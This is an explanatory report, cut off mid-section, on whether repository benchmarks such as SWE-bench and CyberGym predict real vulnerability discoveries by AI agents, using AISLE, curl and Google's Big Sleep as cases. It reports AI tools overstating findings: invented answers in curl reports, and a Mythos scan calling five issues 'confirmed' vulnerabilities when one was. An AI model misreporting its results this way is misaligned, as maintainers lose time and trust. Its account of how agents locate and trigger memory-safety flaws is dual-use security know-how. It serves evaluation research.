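# Real-world AI vulnerability discoveries as an external validity check on repository benchmarks

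## Repository benchmarks, real discoveries and external validity

A repository benchmark gives an AI agent a whole codebase, often thousands of files, and scores what the agent produces, which may be an edit to the code, an input that makes the program fail, or a written report. An agent is a language model plus its scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control program that let the model open files and run commands. AI developers publish benchmark scores as evidence of what their models can do in software engineering and computer security. AI systems have also begun to find previously unknown security flaws, or vulnerabilities, in real software. A field discovery is a vulnerability that someone finds this way and that a person able to judge it confirms.

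Real-world vulnerability discoveries by AI offer an outside check on repository benchmarks. External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test's own tasks and conditions, and without it a benchmark score is of limited interest. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns that people now treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence to justify it.

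Checking external validity here means answering two questions. The first is whether the discoveries needed anything beyond general coding skill, meaning the ability to read, search, edit and run code as ordinary software work requires. The second is whether models with higher benchmark scores find more vulnerabilities in real software, and whether the score can be used to predict how many more.

### Terms from security testing

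The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions, including one that covers any software mistake that permits unintended behaviour. The choice of definition affects any count of discoveries, because a crash on a malformed file meets this looser definition but meets the CVE Program's only if an attacker could use it to do harm.

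The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities. It assigns each one an identifier, a CVE ID, so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw. Researchers who test AI agents use "zero-day" to mean a previously unknown vulnerability, whether or not anyone has exploited it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry instead describes an attack that exploits such a vulnerability.

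Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to try to make it fail. In coverage-guided fuzzing, according to the *fuzz testing* page for Fuchsia, a Google operating system, the engine records which inputs reach new parts of the code and generates further inputs from those. Someone must first write a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. Code that no harness reaches is not fuzzed, however long the fuzzer runs.

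Many memory errors do no visible damage when they happen. Fuzzers therefore rely on sanitizers, which are checks compiled into a program that stop it and report when certain errors occur. In its documentation, Google calls AddressSanitizer the most important sanitizer to fuzz with. It detects memory-safety errors such as reading past the end of a reserved block of memory.

OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. A major security benchmark took its tasks from the OSS-Fuzz archive, and years of fuzzing have already removed many of the easier bugs from the projects that AI systems now search.

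### How SWE-bench and CyberGym set and grade a task

*SWE-bench* is a benchmark of ordinary software repair. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected the accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

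In each task, the agent receives the text of an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The issue averages 195 words and the codebase about 438,000 lines. The agent must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests, and the task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and all of those tests pass. At least one of the tests failed before the human fix, and a median of 51 others check that the edit has not broken existing behavior. The score is the percentage of issues resolved.

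*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes *SWE-bench Verified* as a revised set of tasks that OpenAI produced with the SWE-bench team to address overly specific tests and vague issue descriptions. No revision changes the fact that in every bug-fixing task a user has already noticed and described the problem, which matters more for security.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vulnerabilities. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, all taken from the OSS-Fuzz archive and disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. For each flaw it finds, OSS-Fuzz keeps a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability, and reruns it on later versions to check whether the developers have fixed the flaw. The researchers used this record to identify the day of the fix, then searched that day's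 code changes for the first one after which the input no longer triggered the flaw. That change is the patch, and the agent works on the code as it was just before.

The main task is a reproduction task, in which the agent learns of a known vulnerability and must trigger it. It goes as follows.

1. The agent receives a short description of the vulnerability, with a median length of 24 words, and the unpatched codebase. One description, for example, reports that a module does not properly check the length of uncompressed data, which can lead to a read or write beyond a block of memory.
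2. The agent also has a runnable copy of the unpatched program. It searches the code, constructs a candidate input and submits it.
3. The environment returns the program's exit code and output, and the agent can revise the input and try again.
4. The grader runs the input on the unpatched and the patched program, both with sanitizers switched on. The input must crash the unpatched version and must not crash the patched one.

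The last condition ties the crash to the right bug. If an input crashes both the vulnerable and patched versions, the agent has either triggered a different flaw or exposed an incomplete fix. This fails a reproduction test, but it could be the more valuable result for a security team because it may point to a bug that nobody has reported. The first version of Wang, Shi and colleagues' *CyberGym* (2025) counted any crash of the patched program as a success, though it reported these crashes separately from reproductions. The 2026 rule measures reproduction more strictly, but it excludes from the score one kind of result that can lead to real discoveries.

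CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent gets at the start. At level 0, the agent has only the unpatched codebase and isn't told which vulnerability to look for, a task called open-ended discovery. Level 1, the main task, adds a description of the vulnerability. Level 2 adds a stack trace from the original crash, which lists the functions that were running at that moment with their files and line numbers. Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code. Each addition includes a localization hint, which is information about where in the code to look, and agents succeed more often when they have more of this information.

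Level 0 tests discovery, but Wang and colleagues chose reproduction as the headline test, explaining in 2025 that discovery depends heavily on chance. Fuzzing researchers recommend measuring it with 30 runs of 24 hours each, which would be prohibitively expensive with AI agents. Reproduction is cheaper to test, and a script can grade it reliably. This reasoning is sound for benchmark design, but the standard score therefore comes from a task in which somebody else has already found the vulnerability.

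SWE-bench and CyberGym both place the agent in a large codebase and reward it for finding the few relevant lines, but they require different outputs. A SWE-bench patch often changes one small area, whereas a CyberGym input has to travel from the point where the program accepts data, through all the intervening code, to the faulty line, and reach it in the state that triggers the error. Wang and colleagues argue that this demands a deeper understanding of the whole codebase. They also acknowledge that CyberGym covers only sanitizer-detectable memory-safety errors in C and C++ programs, which excludes flaws such as an error in the logic of a login page.

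### What it means for a benchmark to be valid

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a construct and a criterion. A construct is an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. A criterion is something an observer can measure, such as the share of questions in a particular textbook that a system answers correctly. Skill at finding vulnerabilities is a construct, while yield, the number of confirmed, distinct vulnerabilities found for a stated set of targets and a stated effort, is a criterion.

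Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for it. One common fault is that a task also requires something the designers did not mean to test. For example, CyberGym's designers noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the task early. Its low score partly reflects that behavior, so it is not purely a measure of security skill.

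Comparing tests helps to expose such faults. Two tests of the same ability should give scores that rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on tests of different abilities should diverge, which they call discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both requirements as central to construct validity. If SWE-bench and CyberGym ranked every model in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, it would be hard to argue from the scores alone that CyberGym measures a separate security ability.

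External validity is a separate question, because a test can measure the right ability but only under its own conditions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) raises the concern that an evaluation may be limited to artificial laboratory conditions. In CyberGym's main task, the agent gets a description of a bug known to be in the code and immediate feedback from a sanitizer. In real projects, there may be no bug left to find, the agent has no description to work from, and the project's maintainers have to be convinced that a report is real.

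Predictive validity is narrower and easier to test. It is how well a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, says the outcome of interest for agents is performance in real deployment, which here means yield. No benchmark has predictive validity in general. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. SWE-bench could be a good measure of how well a model fixes reported issues and still be a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities it will find.

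### Right order, wrong number

Benchmark scores can also predict real discoveries to different degrees. Suppose three models take a reproduction benchmark and then search two groups of projects for vulnerabilities, with the same scaffold and budget. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Benchmark score | Bugs found in lightly tested projects | Bugs found in heavily fuzzed projects |
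| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 4 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 30 | 2 |

The benchmark ranks the models correctly in both groups, so anyone who only wants to pick the best model can rely on it. But the results for A and B in the lightly tested projects suggest that ten points of score correspond to one bug, which predicts six bugs for C, and C finds 30. In the heavily fuzzed projects, the same rule again predicts six, but C finds two. A software maintainer using this rule to decide how many people to assign to incoming reports would be badly wrong in either case.

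These numbers can have an ordinary explanation. If *N* bugs remain in the targets and the system finds each with probability *p*, the expected yield is *N* × *p*. A benchmark score at best estimates *p* for bugs that come with a description. It doesn't measure *N*, because every benchmark task contains a bug by design.

The jump from B to C may occur because an unaided search is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time completes a chain of ten in about 11% of attempts. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes it in about 35%, more than three times as often. If a benchmark supplies the first three steps, the two models complete the remaining seven in about 21% and 48% of attempts. The better model then succeeds only a little more than twice as often, so the benchmark understates how many times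 more bugs it would find unaided.

### Why skill and prediction need separate answers

Knowing whether the discoveries took special security skill or only ordinary coding skill is not enough to establish whether a coding benchmark predicts them.

An agent can find a vulnerability by reading a recent bug fix, searching the rest of the codebase for the same mistake and discovering a second copy. This involves searching, reading and running code, which are routine programming tasks, but SWE-bench scores might still not predict which models make such discoveries. In SWE-bench, the agent starts with an issue that describes what is wrong, so the score does not measure whether it would decide to follow up that particular fix or recognise the second copy as a security problem. The result also depends on the budget and on whether a second copy exists. Salaudeen and colleagues also list a statistical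 problem among the risks to this kind of validity. If all the models have nearly the same score, the scores will not show a relationship with anything else, even if one exists.

A coding benchmark could just as well predict real discoveries without testing the skills they require. A discovery might require detailed knowledge of how a program lays out its memory, which few SWE-bench tasks are likely to call for. But if training a model to write better code also improves its grasp of memory errors, its coding score will rise along with its yield of discoveries and will predict that yield well. Salaudeen and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on college linear algebra, the olympiad test is valid for that use, even when nobody agrees on what ability it measures.

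Researchers can learn which skills a discovery used from an account of how the system reached it, preferably along with a second run with some tool or piece of information removed. Testing whether benchmark scores predict discoveries requires scores for several models that worked under the same conditions and the number of vulnerabilities each found, including models that found none. One well-documented discovery can answer much of the question about skills, but it cannot show whether scores predict discoveries because it is only one data point.

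## Counting what AI systems have found in real software

AISLE, a company that develops commercial AI systems for finding vulnerabilities, has a long enough record to show how much a count of discoveries depends on its rules. AISLE (2026) reports that its autonomous analyzer found all 12 vulnerabilities in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, an open-source library for encrypting communications. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that AISLE's staff built from part of the company's public list, reports that the full list had reached 287 CVEs, including 134 rated High or Critical, across 78 projects by July 2026.

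The OpenSSL flaws are real, since the project's maintainers accepted and fixed them. They were in code that people had reviewed and fuzzed for years, so AI-assisted searches can clearly find unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested software. But the totals of 12 and 287 don't show AISLE's yield, because they leave out how many projects it searched, what the searches cost and how many of its reports maintainers rejected.

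### What counts as one discovery

Crashes are the easiest thing to count because a script can do it. But one bug can crash a program on hundreds of different inputs, and some vulnerabilities never cause a crash. The 12 January vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's own list of advisories, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, include two that don't. In one, a command-line tool signs only the first 16 MB of a larger file and reports success. In the other, an encryption routine can leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted.

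Counting distinct bugs removes duplicate crashes, but someone has to decide when two bugs are the same. Three of the 12 advisories describe the same kind of mistake, in which the code uses a value without first checking its type. Luigino Camastra of AISLE found all three, and OpenSSL developer Bob Beck wrote the fixes. OpenSSL published three CVEs, which makes sense for people who have three places to repair, but someone counting kinds of mistake would get 10 for the release instead of 12. This matters for checking a benchmark because the three may not be independent successes. A system that has found the mistake once can search for it elsewhere. A count can include all three if it marks them as related.

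Counting crashes or distinct bugs does not show whether a flaw could harm anyone, so the count also needs confirmation from the maintainers. For example, the security team at curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks, investigates each report and either accepts it or explains to the reporter why it was rejected, according to curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

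The number of vulnerabilities credited to an AI system can fall a great deal when maintainers check them. In May 2026 curl received a report produced with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, at low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs in all, with hardly any false positives, so its claims about bugs were much more accurate than its claims about vulnerabilities.

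Maintainers also change their minds. In his *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability and then deciding it was "just a bug". A count therefore needs a cut-off date, and someone should recheck the entries later.

Anyone can look up a CVE ID, but the IDs aren't independent of the maintainers' judgement, because curl assigns its own. Still, curl can't simply refuse IDs for trivial vulnerabilities. The CVE Program has an appeals process, and Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts from October 2026 that if curl refuses an ID for a genuine vulnerability, someone else will issue one. He also says he now aims to reject more reports of problems that don't hurt any real user. If he does, a system that searches curl next year could get fewer CVEs than an equally good system got this year.

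A CVE count also leaves out useful repairs. In a post about its work on curl, AISLE reports 29 valid findings, made up of five CVEs and 24 pull requests. It would be a mistake to compare the 29 with another company's CVE total, because it includes the pull requests.

The last option is to weight each vulnerability by severity. Of the 12 vulnerabilities in its January release, OpenSSL rated one High, one Moderate and ten Low. If a High counts for 10 points, a Moderate for 3 and a Low for 1, the release scores 23 points, and 10 of them come from the High flaw. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the release scores 120 points, and 100 of them come from the same flaw. The weights are arbitrary, so it is better to publish the number of vulnerabilities at each severity level.

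Severity ratings are also hard to compare across projects. Nearly half of AISLE's 287 CVEs are rated High or Critical, compared with one in 12 in the January OpenSSL release. Part of that gap may come from differences in who assigned the ratings. The curl project, for example, refuses to use CVSS, the standard numerical severity score, but Stenberg notes that other people assign scores to curl's flaws anyway.

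The best main count for comparing models is probably the number of distinct vulnerabilities that maintainers have confirmed, broken down by severity. Crashes and ordinary bugs belong in separate columns, since they show whether a system that found no vulnerabilities still found other faults.

### Who gets the credit

OpenSSL's advisories credit people, not software systems, with finding each flaw. All 12 from January name AISLE staff. Stanislav Fort appears in eight, sometimes with colleagues, and Camastra in the other four. For CVE-2025-11187, the one rated Moderate, OpenSSL also credits Hamza of Metadust, but doesn't say whether Hamza and AISLE worked together or found the flaw separately. AISLE's claim of 12 out of 12 therefore holds if a shared credit counts in full, and the company has sole credit for 11.

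The security writer Bruce Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) repeats the claim that AISLE's AI system originally discovered all 12 flaws, but it quotes AISLE's own account, so it adds no independent evidence. OpenSSL's credits are a better check on who reported the flaws, though they can't establish how much of the work AISLE's system did.

AISLE's own descriptions of what the AI and the researchers each did vary. The company's technical post credits an autonomous analyzer, while the press release on AISLE's newsroom page (2026) says that its researchers used AI-driven discovery. AI Magazine's *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery* is more specific, saying that AI discovered all 12 and the research team validated them. These statements are compatible, but how much the researchers contributed depends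 on what validation involved. The analyzer did nearly all of the finding if it produced 15 candidates and the researchers discarded three, but the researchers did a large part of it if they had to pick the 12 out of 3,000.

People can also contribute before the model starts. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, quotes the researcher Naveen Sunkavally, who used Anthropic's model Claude to find a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging program. Sunkavally called the discovery "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". He had also written the prompts and set up a target on which Claude could check its findings. He says much of what Claude finds doesn't merit a CVE, so he was also choosing what to report.

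Nobody can measure a figure like 80%. A count can instead record who chose the target, who built the tools, who sorted the output and who wrote the report. To compare models, the same people should do these jobs in the same way for each model, so that differences in human skill aren't mistaken for differences between models.

Public credits can also understate what AI has found. Garrity reports that Chrome's CVE disclosures for the year to May 2026 were up 563% on the year before. He suspects AI tools were responsible, and Google had confirmed it was taking part in Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos. But he found no confirmation of which tools drove the rise. Counting only flaws explicitly credited to AI will leave out any that AI found without being credited, but attributing the whole rise to AI will include flaws that people found without it.

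### What to divide by

The denominator in "12 of 12" is the number of vulnerabilities in one OpenSSL release, which depends on how many other people were looking and when OpenSSL published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reports that AISLE began analysing OpenSSL in August 2025 and that the January release gathered its remaining findings into one update. If OpenSSL had published the same flaws over several releases, alongside flaws found by other people, AISLE's share of each release could have been lower with no change in its system.

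AISLE also claims 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs "assigned in 2025", though OpenSSL published ten of those 13 in January 2026 under 2025 identifiers. A count across several releases is more informative. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (2026), Fort reports that AISLE found three of four vulnerabilities in September 2025, 12 of 12 in January 2026 and five of seven in April 2026. If those figures are right, AISLE found 20 of 23, which is unlikely to be explained by luck in a single release. These shares don't show how hard AISLE had to search.

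One way to measure effort is to count the projects searched. Dividing 287 CVEs by 78 projects gives 3.7 per project, but the list contains only projects where AISLE found something. The average would be 2.9 if the company had searched 100 projects in total, and 0.29 if it had searched 1,000.

The number of runs matters because a model can find a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. A system that finds a flaw in every run is much more useful than one that finds it once in fifty, though either result counts as one CVE. Reporting the cost allows a fair comparison between a cheap model run many times and an expensive one run once. Prices change, so the record should also include the model version, the date and the amount of text processed.

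The hours people spend on this work are seldom public, but curl has one example. A security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on its code and produced 22 issues. As of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026, curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. Stenberg only presumes that the engineer used OpenAI's models, so the result can't be used to measure any particular model.

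The total should also include the hours that maintainers spend. The curl team's work on the five Mythos claims was part of the effort it took to find that one vulnerability, even though Anthropic didn't pay for it.

Even with all this recorded, two searches of the same project may not be comparable, because developers fix the bugs that earlier searches find. Before Mythos, curl's developers had used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was notably better than these tools, but he points out that they had more and easier bugs to find. His scan therefore can't rank the systems. To rank them, someone would have to run them all on the same version of the code.

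### What false reports look like to maintainers

Vendors' lists of CVEs leave out rejected reports, but the curl project has published years of evidence about them. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by May 2026 the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In the years before 2025, a little over 15% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. The share fell below 5% in 2025, as people sent in what Stenberg calls "AI slop", text that reads like a security report but describes a flaw that doesn't exist.

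An early case shows why such reports take so much time to handle. In December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in clear English and proposed a fix. Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times and found nothing wrong. He then asked the reporter questions, received several invented answers and closed the case that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but couldn't be sure.

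The curl project ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Reports began to improve around March. In one week that spring, the project received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of April 11, 2026. Most of the reports involved AI, but the mistaken ones now tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

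| Reports or search | Number submitted | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reports, two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
| Bounty reports, in a tally from after December 2023 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
| All reports, 2025 | Not given | Below 5% |
| All reports, one week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, one week | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 by June 12, 2026 |

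The table doesn't show that Mythos was more accurate, because the last two rows come from single searches and not all of the Trail of Bits issues were claims of a vulnerability.

daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share back at about 15 to 16%. This is second-hand, but it fits his other figures. A report a day at 15% would give about 55 confirmed vulnerabilities a year, and the summary says that curl may publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026. The share is about the same as before the slop arrived, yet the number of real vulnerabilities is much higher because there are so many more reports. Researchers should therefore publish the number of confirmed findings as well as the share.

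Better models probably explain some of the recovery, but curl had also stopped paying for reports, which removed a reason to send in bad ones. The searches by AISLE and others that led to hundreds of fixes began around the second half of 2025, while the overall confirmed share was at its lowest, below 5%. That share covers both careful researchers and people who paste in whatever a chatbot produces, so it can't be used as the error rate of any one system.

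Counts over time also depend on how much work the maintainers can take on. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because they were exhausted by the volume. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that they then had 22 vulnerabilities to announce with the October 14 release. A monthly chart of curl's incoming reports would show a sharp drop in July, regardless of any change in the models.

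On October 26 the project moved low- and medium-severity reports to its public issue tracker in response to overload. Maintainers label each report with a severity or as not a vulnerability, and anyone can object. The change also gives researchers a public record of rejected claims.

### Counts that cover several vendors

The Berkeley Vulnerability Initiative's Agentic Vulnerability Coverage Map, by Corban Villa, Darya Kaviani, Alice Cheriton and Raluca Ada Popa, covers many vendors, so it doesn't rely on one company's list. Simecek and colleagues describe it as a daily census of CVEs attributed to agentic systems, and say it also tracks the types of vulnerability where those systems are gaining or losing ground. They suggest using it to judge how representative AISLE's discoveries are.

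Simecek and colleagues give neither the census's totals nor its rules for including a CVE. The rules matter because of the attribution problem. Counting every flaw that a vendor says its AI found would produce a larger total than counting only those with a published account of the search. The compilers of a census also have to decide whether to include a case like Sunkavally's, in which a person directed a general-purpose model.

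In a separate count, VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, identified 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery across two datasets, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The exploitation rate gives some idea of practical importance without relying on severity ratings, but this figure is early, since evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

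The same article shows how widely totals for a single company can vary. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. Its public disclosure ledger had 1,611 entries, 126 of which had become published CVEs. The other findings could include duplicates, ordinary bugs, and findings waiting for review or a fix, so they were not necessarily false. Comparing Anthropic's 23,019 findings with AISLE's 287 CVEs means comparing the output of a search with what remains after maintainers have checked it.

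### Successes are announced and failures are not

Companies usually decide whether to publicise a search after they know the result. Suppose 20 teams with equally good systems search one project each, and each team has a 10% chance of finding a vulnerability. On average, two will succeed. If only those two publish, readers will see two searches and two genuine discoveries, which suggests a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 10%.

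Maintainers' records correct only part of this. The curl project can publish the reports it rejects, but a search that finds nothing usually produces no report. The Mythos scan is a partial exception because Stenberg agreed to it in advance and then described the result. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

A public negative result shows only that one system, with one setup and budget, found nothing. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory-safety flaw in curl, CVE-2026-92392, after using the company's new OSS Scanner. Stenberg's team rated it HIGH, its first such rating since October 2023. Unless the flaw entered the code after May, the Mythos scan missed it.

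Unreported failures can distort a benchmark check in two ways. If weak models find nothing and their developers don't report it, the data include only strong models, which makes a real link between scores and discoveries hard to see. If someone runs a weak model a thousand times and reports only its one success, the model looks as capable as a strong one that found the same flaw on its first attempt, and the benchmark appears to have ranked them wrongly.

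## Google's Big Sleep: which skills a discovery used

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. In November 2024 Project Zero announced the agent's first discovery in real software, a memory error in the database engine SQLite, and published extracts from the agent's log with commentary. The log shows what people gave the agent beforehand, what it tried and where it went wrong, whereas a list of CVEs shows only that a search succeeded. This makes the discovery a good case for examining whether the model needed more than general coding skill.

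### Splitting a discovery into six steps

The model may do only some of the work in a discovery. One way to examine a discovery is to divide it into six steps and record whether the model, the scaffold or a person did each step, and whether ordinary software work also requires it.

| Step | What it involves | Counterpart in ordinary software work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target | Picking a project, and which part of it to search | Deciding which component to review first |
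| Forming a hypothesis | Guessing what might be wrong, and where | Guessing the cause of a reported bug |
| Tracing code | Following data through the program to see whether the guess holds | Learning how unfamiliar code works before changing it |
| Constructing an input | Writing a file, query or request that reaches the suspect code in the right state | Writing a test that reproduces a bug |
| Running and debugging | Running the input, reading the result and adjusting | The same |
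| Judging security relevance | Deciding whether an attacker could reach the flaw and gain anything from it | Ranking bugs by the harm they do to users |

The last step has the weakest counterpart in ordinary programming. Programmers often rank bugs by how much trouble they cause, but they seldom have to ask what an attacker could achieve by triggering one.

Credit for a step should go to the source of the information it used. If a prompt tells the agent to look at a particular function, a person supplied part of the hypothesis. If a sanitizer stops the program and reports the faulty line, the scaffold did part of the debugging. If an account leaves a step out, that step should be recorded as "unknown", because crediting the model by default could make a discovery look more autonomous than it was.

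The choice of target can change what an agent appears to be good at. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that half of the flaws Google's threat analysts identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The analysts think this is largely because people often point their agents at infrastructure and sensitive privilege boundaries.

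### Naptime and the effect of tools on benchmark scores

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a framework that Project Zero began developing in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. The tests they used are short, automatically generated programs with memory errors.

In Meta's version, the model receives a program's whole source file and must reply with an input that makes the program misbehave. It can't write out any reasoning or run the program. Meta's researchers found that no model did very well, and concluded that language models in their present state weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

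Glazunov and Brand thought the format was unrealistically difficult. A human researcher forms an idea, tries it and revises it, so Naptime lets a model do the same. It provides a code browser, a sandbox for Python scripts, a debugger and a reporting tool the model can use to claim success. A separate controller then checks whether the program crashed. The model can make several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

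Both versions used the same models, so the differences across each row below come from the scaffold and the number of attempts. The scores are for the buffer overflow tests, where the maximum is 1.00.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
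| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Glazunov and Brand's headline claim was an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. This combines the effect of Naptime with the effect of extra attempts, because Naptime needed more than one attempt to reach 1.00. When GPT-4 Turbo had 20 attempts both with and without Naptime, Naptime raised its score fivefold. With one attempt each, the increase was about 35-fold, though from a score near zero.

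Meta's prompt also ranked the models in a way that was a poor guide to what they could do with tools. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored far higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with Naptime the order reversed and the gap became much larger. Every success under Meta's prompt earned partial credit of 0.50, which only required an input whose length fell within a certain four-byte range. The GPT models' answers varied more, so they hit that range more often.

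The weaker models gained little from Naptime, partly for reasons unrelated to security. Smaller models had trouble chaining several tool calls without a mistake. The prompt also omitted that there was a vulnerability to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. The added sentence contained no technique, so much of the low score came from the model not understanding the task.

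A second set of tests, on more advanced memory errors, shows how much scores can depend on details of the test programs. Compiling the programs with AddressSanitizer makes crashes more consistent, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score under Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. Glazunov and Brand also noticed that some programs had an unintended solution, a check near the start that crashed on invalid characters. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime and 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, slightly below that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell only from 0.60 to 0.58.

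These tests cover tracing code, constructing an input and debugging. They don't test the choice of target, because every program in them contains a bug. Glazunov and Brand stressed this limit, writing that "a large part of security research is finding the right places to look".

About four months later, Big Sleep found the SQLite vulnerability in a run that used Gemini 1.5 Pro. That model had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows under Meta's prompt and 0.99 with Naptime. The score with tools looks like the better predictor of what the model could do on real software, but one discovery can't show how accurate it was. The team had also developed the scaffold further by then and published no SQLite results for other models.

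### The SQLite discovery, step by step

The Big Sleep team chose SQLite as the target for its agent. Earlier in 2024, Team Atlanta had found a bug in SQLite during the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities. The Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find a more serious one.

The team also gave the agent a starting point, using a method based on variant analysis, in which a researcher takes a patched bug and searches for similar bugs that are still unpatched. The team favours this approach partly because attackers keep exploiting variants of patched flaws. It also thought the method suited the language models of the time better than an open-ended search, because the agent begins with a concrete theory about what might be wrong.

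Variant analysis uses a patch to look for a different bug that is still present in the latest version, whereas attackers use it to find the bug that it fixes. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to that bug, which attackers can still exploit on devices whose owners haven't installed the patch.

The SQLite experiment was looser than strict variant analysis. The team collected recent commits and manually removed trivial and documentation-only ones. It then gave the agent a commit's message and changed lines, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The team does not mention filtering for security fixes in its published account. The commit that led to the discovery was a large change to how SQLite handles certain queries, and the team describes the bug as only loosely related to it. The agent therefore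 had a localization hint but no description of a vulnerability.

The agent began by summarising the commit and guessing that SQLite might mishandle query conditions in two of the functions involved. After reading more code, it ran a modified version of a test from the commit. The test failed because it needed a component missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent worked this out from the error message, searched the source for a built-in feature that could replace the component, and wrote new inputs. These reached one of the functions it suspected, and the program eventually crashed in a third function it hadn't named.

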